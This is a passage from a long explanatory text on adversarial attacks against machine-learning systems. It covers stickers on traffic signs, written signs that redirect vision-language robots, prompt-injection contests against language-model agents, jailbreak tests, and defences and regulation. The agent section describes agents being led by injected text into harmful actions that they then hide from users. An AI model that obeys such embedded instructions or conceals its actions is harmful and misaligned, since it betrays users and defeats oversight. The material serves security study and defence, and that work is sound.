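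A patch also falls outside the threat model of most defences. Adversarial training usually prepares a network for small changes to every pixel, whereas a patch changes a few pixels by any amount. People can easily see a patch, but that protects a system only if somebody is looking and understands what the sticker is for. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) proposes a different defence, changing the design of the signs. It reports accuracy against simulated stickers and treats this as a lower bound, on the grounds that errors in printing and photographing real ones would weaken the attack.

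### Four cars on a rooftop

Many cars on sale now read road signs with a camera and show them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on these cars. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models from popular brands. They did not name the four models, but all come from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

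The test covered hiding attacks, which are meant to stop a car from recognising a real sign. Wang and colleagues chose the three methods that earlier researchers had shown to transfer between models in physical tests: RP2 (by Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so the team rebuilt them and roughly matched or exceeded the published success rates. Manufacturers keep their models secret, so the team computed each pattern on two public detectors and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars' models.

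One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. With three methods and two public detectors, that made 30 combinations. The researchers placed the altered signs on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons and drove past three times for each combination. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

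The attack worked in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and never worked for the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other models. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign. The published rates did not predict which methods would do best. FTE had the highest, at 89.8%, and its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest, at 18.9%, and accounted for one of the two successes.

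Three runs per combination are very few, since an attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three about a third of the time. But if many of the attacks had worked at around that rate, some combinations should have produced one or two successes, and none did. The researchers estimate that the five brands account for about a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That makes the sample more representative than earlier tests on one car, though one model may not behave like the rest of its brand.

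### Why it is harder to hide a sign than to fake one

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and took the sign away. They waited up to 60 seconds and then drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there. Tracking software typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds after the object leaves view, so these cars evidently store the sign and its location until they have passed it.

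This memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could store the sign. A false sign has to fool the car only once. If an attack succeeds at each moment with probability x, and there are m independent moments during the approach, the probabilities are:

sign hidden throughout = xᵐ

false sign appears = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack hides a real sign in 90% of frames, and the car takes 20 frames as it approaches, the sign stays hidden throughout with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A false sign with the same success rate is almost certain to be detected in at least one frame. Even a false sign that fools the detector in only 10% of frames is detected on about 88% of approaches. To hide a real sign on half of approaches, an attack would have to succeed in 96.6% of frames.

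The example assumes that one frame is enough to store a sign and that success in each frame is independent of the others. But neighbouring frames look alike, so successes and failures tend to come in runs. If all 20 frames succeeded or failed together, both attacks would work 90% of the time. The true success rate for hiding a sign should therefore lie between 12% and 90%, depending on how quickly the view changes.

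The researchers tested printed hiding attacks on the stop sign at different distances. Each attack had used the parameters of the public detector it was tested against. The last row gives their estimate for a car with memory, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and over different times needed to store a sign.

| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
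| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Mean | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Estimate with memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 almost always hides the sign beyond 20 metres, but the detector usually detects it within 10 metres, which is enough for a car that remembers what it has detected. False signs made with SIB did far better. By the same kind of estimate, the detector would report them on 87.6% of approaches when the attacker knows the detector, and on 64.2% when the attack has to transfer to an unknown one. For hiding a sign with SIB, the figures are 45.1% and 12.4%.

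Memory cannot fully explain why attacks failed on the rooftop. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Some of the failures probably came from ordinary differences between the public detectors and the manufacturers' models, which the researchers could not examine.

Two features of the test may also make the cars look safer than they are. First, the team drove at 5 miles per hour for safety. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 miles per hour it takes less than four, so it has fewer chances to store the sign, and hiding the sign becomes easier according to the researchers' formula. Second, the team tried only hiding attacks on the cars. The 6.67% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a false sign would fool them, which is easier than hiding a real one according to the team's analysis.

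### Written signs that robots obey

Some newer robots and drones use a vision-language model to decide what to do. The model receives camera pictures and a task, and answers in words such as "stop" or "turn left", which other software converts into movement. Such a model can read, so an attacker may be able to influence it with an ordinary written sign. This is a physical form of prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in material that it reads as if its user had given them. (The more familiar kind uses documents and web pages.)

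*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three simulated tasks and a small robotic vehicle. In the first task, a drone must choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. The second uses DriveLM, a driving system that answers questions about road scenes, and the third uses CloudTrack, which searches for a described vehicle from the air. The attacker can place a sign in view and knows the task and the model's standing instructions, but not its parameters. The researchers optimised the signs on one set of pictures and tested them on another. The table gives the share of cases in which the model produced the answer the attacker wanted, with and without a sign. The last two rows come from the real vehicle.

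| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking (CloudTrack) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

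Burbano and colleagues' headline success rate for aerial tracking is "up to 95.5%", but the attack averaged 91–92% against GPT-4o. InternVL, a smaller open model, often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so its success rate overstates the sign's effect. In the driving task, the sign raised InternVL's rate by only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the higher rates for GPT-4o to its better reading.

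In the test with a real vehicle, the researchers parked a second robot directly ahead, so the correct command was to stop, and photographed the scene through the vehicle's camera under different lighting. One explanation generated by GPT-4o mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but gave the sign as the reason for moving forward. The researchers also ran complete drone flights in a simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign. The attacks also worked in Chinese and Spanish, which bystanders may not be able to read.

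In the landing task, as with the turtle, an attack made for one view did not generalise well. Signs tailored to a single picture succeeded 84% of the time on that picture but 48% on new ones. Signs optimised over many pictures succeeded 73% of the time on those pictures and 71% on new ones.

### Later tests and their conditions

In *CHAI*, the attacker knows the robot's task. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. They tested ten models in simulated streets and buildings, and the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in most combinations of model and task. On a real ground vehicle performing navigation tasks, the success rate ranged from 80% to 98% across six models.

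Those rates depended on a clear view. With GPT-4o, success on the real vehicle fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five. It was 12% at a viewing angle of 60 degrees and 30% when rough ground blurred the pictures. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes of viewpoint, which their figures support up to about 20 degrees but not at 60. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained the attacker's chosen word, so a model that quoted the sign but refused to follow it would count as fooled.

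In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on smart glasses, which some blind and partially sighted people use to find their way. They used a stricter rule for counting an attack as successful. In a navigation test, for example, the model had to give the wrong direction without attributing its answer to the text in the scene. They took more than 200 photographs through a pair of Meta glasses and tested 12 models. At one metre, the success rate was 66.7% for Qwen3-VL-235B, 26.2% for GPT-4o and 11.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. At 2.5 metres, the rates were 28.6%, 0% and 2.4%. GPT-4o's rates were lower than in the vehicle test, which may be partly due to the stricter rule, though the tasks and signs also differed.

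Larger models were generally easier to mislead in this study, perhaps because they read small or slanted text more reliably. The attacks changed judgements about safety or direction more easily than descriptions of people or events. Under conditions favourable to the attack, Qwen3-VL-235B gave the attacker's answer every time it was asked whether the way ahead was safe.

The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists several other attacks from the same year. One delivers instructions to a robot through sound, laser range-finder data and text that its camera sees. Researchers have tested several of the listed attacks only in simulation, so evidence from real machines is still limited. That evidence is also becoming dated, because the vehicle experiments used models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1, which their developers have since replaced.

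### Defences against written commands

The simplest defence would be to make the robot ignore all text in the scene. Burbano and colleagues object that robots need to read signs, for instance when a road worker holds one up to redirect traffic. Accepting instructions only from authenticated people could work in a household, where the robot can recognise everyone who may give it orders, but not in a public street or a disaster zone.

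Li and colleagues built a more selective filter that tries to remove only the dangerous text. It finds all the text in a picture, uses a separate language model to score how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the pieces with high scores. The filter reduced the attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B from 100% to between 11.5% and 15.3% on three kinds of task, and against GPT-4o from 61.5% to 11.5% on safety questions. If the filter is too aggressive, it may also remove text that the user needs. The team describes it as a prototype with preliminary tests. An attacker who knew about it could look for wording that the scoring model rates as harmless, and defences against pixel changes have often failed against such adaptive attacks.

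*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares three simple defences for robots that handle objects: a warning in the model's instructions, a second check before the robot acts, and masking of text in the picture. In tests with 20 attack texts and three recent models, all three defences substantially reduced the attacks' success rate, but how well each worked depended on the model. A developer would therefore have to repeat the tests after changing models.

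None of these defences gives a guarantee. Burbano and colleagues suggest adapting the provable defences against adversarial patches, because a sign, like a patch, covers only a limited part of the image. They also argue that filtering alone will not be enough, and that a robot must check whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task. A system that did this reliably would not drive into an obstacle, no matter who had written the sign.

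### From the laboratory to a deployed system

Laboratory success has been a good guide to whether a type of model has a weakness, but not to how often an attack will work on a particular product. Researchers used physical objects to fool image classifiers, then detectors, then vision-language models, and two of the published attacks worked every time on a car that people can buy. But the success rate was 51.6% in the laboratory and 6.67% on commercial cars, where several conditions changed at once. The cars used models unfamiliar to the attackers, combined information over the whole approach to a sign, and had to miss the sign completely for the attack to count.

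The gap between test results and real attacks may be smaller for robots that run on a commercial language model. An attacker usually has to guess how a car's sign reader works, but can often test signs beforehand on the same language model that a robot uses. Success in those tests should carry over fairly well if the robot's camera gets a close, clear view. Whether the robot then does any damage depends on the rest of the machine. For example, a separate distance sensor that cuts the motor in front of an obstacle would stop the robot whatever command the model gave.

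The 28 unsuccessful combinations also show only that three published methods, computed on public detectors, mostly do not transfer to these cars. Someone who bought one of the cars and kept adjusting a sign might still find an attack that works. To estimate that risk, a manufacturer would have to let testers attack the complete vehicle repeatedly, at normal speeds and with false signs as well as hidden ones.

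## What adversarial inputs mean for security-critical systems

Accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor measure of security for machine-learning systems such as spam filters, malware scanners and face-recognition gates, because some people profit from these systems' errors and deliberately search for them. These attackers can usually try more than once.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A filter that is wrong on one input in 1,000 will make about 1,000 errors on a million randomly chosen inputs. Most of those errors benefit nobody. But an attacker who finds a single error can keep submitting the same input, and the filter will get it wrong every time until somebody changes the filter. A filter with a measured accuracy of 99.9% can therefore be wrong on every input the attacker sends.

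The attacker may need many attempts to find that first error. As with false road signs, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 95%. If the developer cuts p to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for the same chance, which may be no obstacle to an automated attack. Even a tiny error rate may not be enough to protect a system. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites an artificial task on which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model got fewer than one in 100 million test inputs wrong.

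Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers improve by learning from their failures, but some targets may resist any number of attempts. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed against one system in ten and none succeed against the other nine. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but 300 attempts on each system will break only one of the ten. A tester should therefore report both the success rate per attempt and the share of targets that eventually fail.

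Attempts also cost money. If a success is worth $1,000 to the attacker and 1% of attempts succeed, the attack is profitable if each attempt costs less than $10. A defender can make the attack unprofitable without removing every error, for example by limiting attempts per account, delaying the system's answers or quickly correcting any error that someone exploits.

### Malware, faces and filters

Gmail uses a neural network called Magika, alongside older tools, to identify the type of each attachment, because running every advanced malware detector on every file would be too slow. It then sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika rather than the scanners. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the PDF scanner may never examine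 it.

The researchers knew everything about Magika, because Google had published the model and Gmail used the same parameters. They fooled it in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes in a file. With Gmail's permission, they also showed that malware altered in this way could get past the entire system.

They then helped Google's engineers deploy a more resistant version, which depends partly on keeping some details secret. Against that version, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the researchers chose the 50-byte limit themselves. As Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, a real attacker has no reason to stop at 50, because a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it does its damage.

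Attacks on face recognition range from laboratory demonstrations to large-scale fraud. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and others printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face-recognition network identify the wearer as someone else. They knew the network's parameters. In 2017, the Vietnamese security company Bkav announced that it had unlocked an iPhone X with a mask. It needed detailed measurements of the owner's face but no access to Apple's network. ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a fraud that began in China in 2018. Two people bought photographs of faces, turned them into videos and used the videos to pass the identity check of a local government tax service. They collected about $77 million through false invoices. They needed stolen photographs and a way to replace the live camera picture, but they did not need to know the model's parameters.

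Attackers also improvise against content filters. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches must evade software that compares their video with the original broadcast. Gilmer and colleagues report that these streamers crop the picture or film a television screen, and that some pirates have hidden films inside 360-degree videos on YouTube. These attackers may know nothing about the filter except whether a video stays online. Their changes are obvious to viewers, who don't mind because they want to see the match.

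Phishing pages imitate a genuine website to steal passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a security company that detects such pages with deep learning. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing samples, which human experts had to check. Most were out of distribution. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found evasion techniques that were decades old and required no access to the model.

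### Two critiques of the research

In most of these cases, the attackers used simpler methods than the ones researchers usually study. Gilmer and colleagues examined the literature on defences against small changes to an input, including well over fifty papers with nearly the same rules. Under those rules, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may alter it only within a budget ε. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, and a malware author can rewrite the whole program.

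They also point out that an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the system gets one wrong, which they call the test set attack. Defences that reduce accuracy on clean inputs, as adversarial training usually does, make this attack easier. To see whether robustness to small changes carries over to other changes, they tested Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, then the best defence of its kind. Its accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the unimportant background pixels, by as much as they liked. When they drew random lines across the picture instead, the network made an error after a median of six tries.

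Apruzzese and colleagues focus on what attackers do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so the query count was a poor measure of effort.

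A sensible attacker chooses the cheapest method that works. Yet of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three estimated the cost of an attack in dollars, and none included the cost of human labour. Researchers also tend to attack a model on its own, whereas a company's model is usually one part of a larger system, as Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also observe in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past all of them.

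This evidence has gaps. The phishing samples came from pages that the detector found difficult, so they would not include an attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that real attackers never compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that detect network intruders, but it relies on their earlier work and adds no new survey of attackers.

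### The case for worst-case testing

Ian Goodfellow, who helped to invent FGSM, co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues but disagreed with part of it. In a separate passage, he argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. FGSM examples make up a tiny share of all possible inputs, yet an attacker can produce them at will. To weigh robustness against accuracy on clean inputs, Goodfellow favours the same kind of break-even calculation used earlier for robust networks. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a particular robust model was a better choice than an undefended one if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks of the kind tested.

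The Gmail case gives this position some support. Nasr and colleagues accept that gradient attacks are rarely the easiest option but argue that this case was an exception. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner is laborious, whereas fooling the published file-type model took a standard technique and a few bytes. Such attacks have probably also become cheaper since 2022, because AI agents can now write many of them for a few dollars.

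A developer cannot wait for evidence of real attacks if the first successful one could cause serious harm. Worst-case tests find weaknesses before an attacker does, and they don't require the tester to guess which method the attacker will prefer. Gilmer and colleagues object mainly to the limits that researchers place on the attacker. Their alternative allows any change that preserves the content, which makes it a harder worst-case test. The critiques therefore support choosing the threat model more carefully, but they give developers little reason to stop testing against determined attackers.

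### Sound, and superhuman Go programs

Most research on these attacks concerns pictures, even when the target is a language model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) analysed 65 studies of models that accept several kinds of input. Of these studies, 58 involved images or video and nine involved audio. Adversarial inputs also exist for other kinds of data. Gilmer and colleagues describe sounds that listeners cannot understand but voice assistants interpret as commands, and altered recordings that are 99% similar to the original yet fool speech-to-text software.

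The board game Go is an especially clear test because its best programs play far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in "visits" per move, and more visits generally make the program stronger.

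The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and it used KataGo's network to predict the replies when it looked ahead. This is called gray-box access because the attackers could run the network on any position but could not see its parameters. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player.

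The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary surrounded and captured. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

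The adversary loses even to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats the best human players. Its wins must therefore come from a specific flaw in KataGo and not from general strength. Human experts have learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already begun adding positions from the ring attack to its training games. The second was a more thorough version of this idea. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained an adversary against KataGo and then trained KataGo to beat it. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from KataGo's convolutional network. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each repaired program. The table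 shows results for the first two repairs.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more such training | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, by a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
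| After nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

Tseng and colleagues consider 64 visits enough for superhuman play, so every program in the table was well above human level. The transformer also lost to ring attacks, which suggests the convolutional design was not the cause. The researchers suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that expose its errors.

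With the repairs, each version of KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, and attacks generally succeeded less often when it searched more. But what it learned did not generalise to new ring attacks, even though these attacks looked much like the old ones to a person and were no harder to counter. Training the adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it defeated.

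Go should be one of the easier domains in which to make a program robust. The attacker can make only legal moves, the program trains against opponents from the start, and making it harder to exploit need not make it play worse. These failures are therefore strong evidence that very high average ability does not guarantee good worst-case behaviour. They are weaker evidence about how often other systems will fail, since few attackers can make millions of practice attempts against their target.

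### Prompt injection against language-model agents

A language-model agent can take actions such as reading a user's email, editing code or operating a web browser. To do this, it has to read material from strangers, which may contain prompt injections. As with the signs that misled robots, the attacker can write these in ordinary language and does not need to compute a gradient.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public contest organised with AI companies and British and American government AI institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and then concealed it in its answer to the user. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about an urgent contract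 deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Attacks succeeded at least some of the time against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Even against Opus 4.5, participants eventually succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%).

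Successful attacks were also reusable. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. The 44 attacks that had defeated Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of those that had defeated Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing only a weak model can therefore give a misleading picture of the attacks a strong one will face.

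More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a set of difficult science questions and its vulnerability was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more. They also caution that the contest favoured attackers, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But participants could not adapt an attack during a conversation, whereas real attackers sometimes can.

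Later models have done better, though results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, success would have been almost certain long before the 200th, so attempts evidently succeeded quickly in some scenarios and always failed in others.

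Anthropic's tests of the newer Claude Opus 5 found no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent meets, that result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, a substantial improvement on 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful injections against leading models from every provider, including a version of Gemini 4. Anthropic has a commercial interest in low rates and PromptArmor in high ones, and their tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

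Training on more attacks does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that agents trained on more injection attacks became easier to hijack, and that a large collection may be mostly one attack repeated. The contest also produced a group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Similarly, training KataGo on many examples of one version of the ring attack gave it little protection against the next version.

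Safeguards against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model break its developer's rules, have also improved but remain incomplete. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with hundreds of thousands of automated attempts covering 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most of them. But progress from one model to the next isn't steady. Anthropic found that its later Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although safety instructions on the company's website improved the results.

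### Protecting the whole system

Because no model resists every attack, security depends largely on what happens after the model makes a mistake. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) writes that nobody knows how to secure an AI agent completely. Current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave once it has read anything from a third party, and to limit the damage it can do.

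The most direct way to do this is to limit the agent's permissions. Rescorla gives the example of a malicious email that causes an agent summarising the inbox to send the user's messages to an attacker. If the agent can read email but cannot send anything out, this attack fails even when the model obeys the email's instruction. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so clever wording cannot override it. But an agent with few permissions is less useful. Dziemian and colleagues recommend a more flexible design that keeps untrusted material away from the part of the system that decides which actions to take.

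Independent sensors offer similar protection for machines. In *Hacking AI* (2020), Andrew Lohn of CSET considers a car whose camera mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. The car may still stop if its radar or laser detects crossing traffic, or if its software never lets it cross a blind junction at speed. If an attack fools the camera half the time and the radar 2% of the time, and the failures are independent, it fools both only 1% of the time. Two cameras with similar neural networks would give much less protection, because adversarial examples transfer between models.

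Layers of different filters work on the same principle. The outer layers of Facebook's spam detection are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as repeated queries. The system also delays its response, which makes it harder for a spammer to learn which change affected the result. These delays reduce the number of useful attempts an attacker can make, and the arithmetic above shows that this reduction is valuable.

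Lohn also recommends that people be able to intervene, but human review has limits. The phishing company's 9,000 uncertain cases amount to about 290 a day, which a team of experts can manage. However, reviewers who see only the uncertain cases will miss an adversarial example that makes the model confident. When Lohn altered a photograph of a university building, an image classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. If an agent is hijacked, its final answer may not show the user what it did, and the full record of its actions may be too long to check. Review is probably most useful just before a costly or irreversible action, such as a payment, if the reviewer sees the action itself and not only the agent's description of it.

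### What NIST advises and the EU requires

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is voluntary guidance and does not set a minimum level of robustness. For adversarial examples, it discusses adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (a mathematical proof that a network behaves correctly within stated limits), and warns that each reduces accuracy or requires more computation. It advises developers to test defences with adaptive attacks. For prompt injection, its advice resembles Rescorla's. It suggests that designers assume attacks are possible whenever a model reads untrusted material, give different models different permissions, and let a model reach outside data only through narrow, well-defined interfaces.

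Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets legal requirements only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include many uses of AI in biometric identification, critical infrastructure, recruitment and policing, as well as safety components in products such as machinery. They must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their protection must include measures against poisoned data and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

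Article 15 specifies no perturbation budget, attack or pass mark, so its practical effect will depend largely on technical standards and on how regulators interpret "appropriate". Its description of adversarial inputs sets no limit on the size of the change, so it avoids the narrow threat model that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. It also allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. An ordinary spam filter is not high-risk, so the article does not cover it.

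These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) sets out the new dates.

The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates them. Article 15 therefore does not require anyone to test whether an enemy could fool an image classifier that only the army uses. If the police later use the same classifier, the Act applies to it.

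## Deceiving military machine vision

Each army decides for itself how thoroughly to test the image recognition in its weapons, which its enemies will also try to fool. The public evidence on such deception comes partly from the war in Ukraine, where Russian forces have covered aircraft and trucks with improvised patterns, and partly from experiments in which researchers computed a pattern, printed it and photographed it from above.

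### How a weapon recognises its target

Some weapons compare the image from their camera with a stored one. Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which Ukraine uses, use an infrared camera to find the target at the end of the flight. The War Zone's September 2024 article *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* explains that such seekers check possible targets against a library loaded before launch, and that radio jamming does not affect them.

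Manufacturers keep the matching methods secret, but a textbook version is correlation. The program lays the stored picture over part of the camera picture and computes

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² )

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the camera picture, tᵢ is its brightness in the stored picture, and x̄ and t̄ are the averages. A perfect match gives r = 1, and unrelated pictures give a value near 0. Suppose half of the stored picture is bright wing and half is dark tarmac. If dark objects cover half of the wing, r falls to 0.58. A seeker that requires r to be at least 0.7 would then reject a real bomber.

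Other weapons use a trained detector instead of a stored picture. A detector such as YOLOv3, which several of the experiments below use, draws boxes around parts of an image. For each box, it estimates the probability that the box contains an object, called the "objectness" score, and what the object is. The software reports a target when the score passes a threshold.

A target detector can miss a real target, accept a decoy, or mistake a civilian object for a military one. Raising its detection threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The share of its reports that are false alarms also depends on how rare targets are. If a drone surveys a road with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military trucks, and its detector recognises 90% of the trucks but mistakes 2% of the civilian vehicles for them, it reports 18 real targets and about 20 civilian vehicles.

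Because armies rarely publish their error rates, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) looks at crashes involving self-driving cars in California in 2023. In half of them, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, probably after the car had braked for an obstacle that did not exist. Missed detections accounted for only 10%. These are shares of crashes, not error rates, but they suggest that false detections in a weapon deserve as much attention as missed ones.

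### Tyres on bombers

From about August 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base, about 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. Some observers thought the tyres were meant as crude armour, while The War Zone argued that they were meant to confuse image-matching seekers.

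In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported the second explanation at a think tank in Washington. She said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above if it has tyres on its wings. The War Zone treated this as confirmation of Russia's purpose. However, in the remarks it quoted, Moore described a weakness of the models and did not mention any missile or drone missing a bomber because of the tyres.

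Russia has also tried the opposite deception, painting silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2. A silhouette is meant to produce a false detection, which wastes a missile and may spare a real aircraft. At one naval base, the Russians painted the outline of a submarine and added a fake sail, the tower that rises from a submarine's hull.

### Striped trucks

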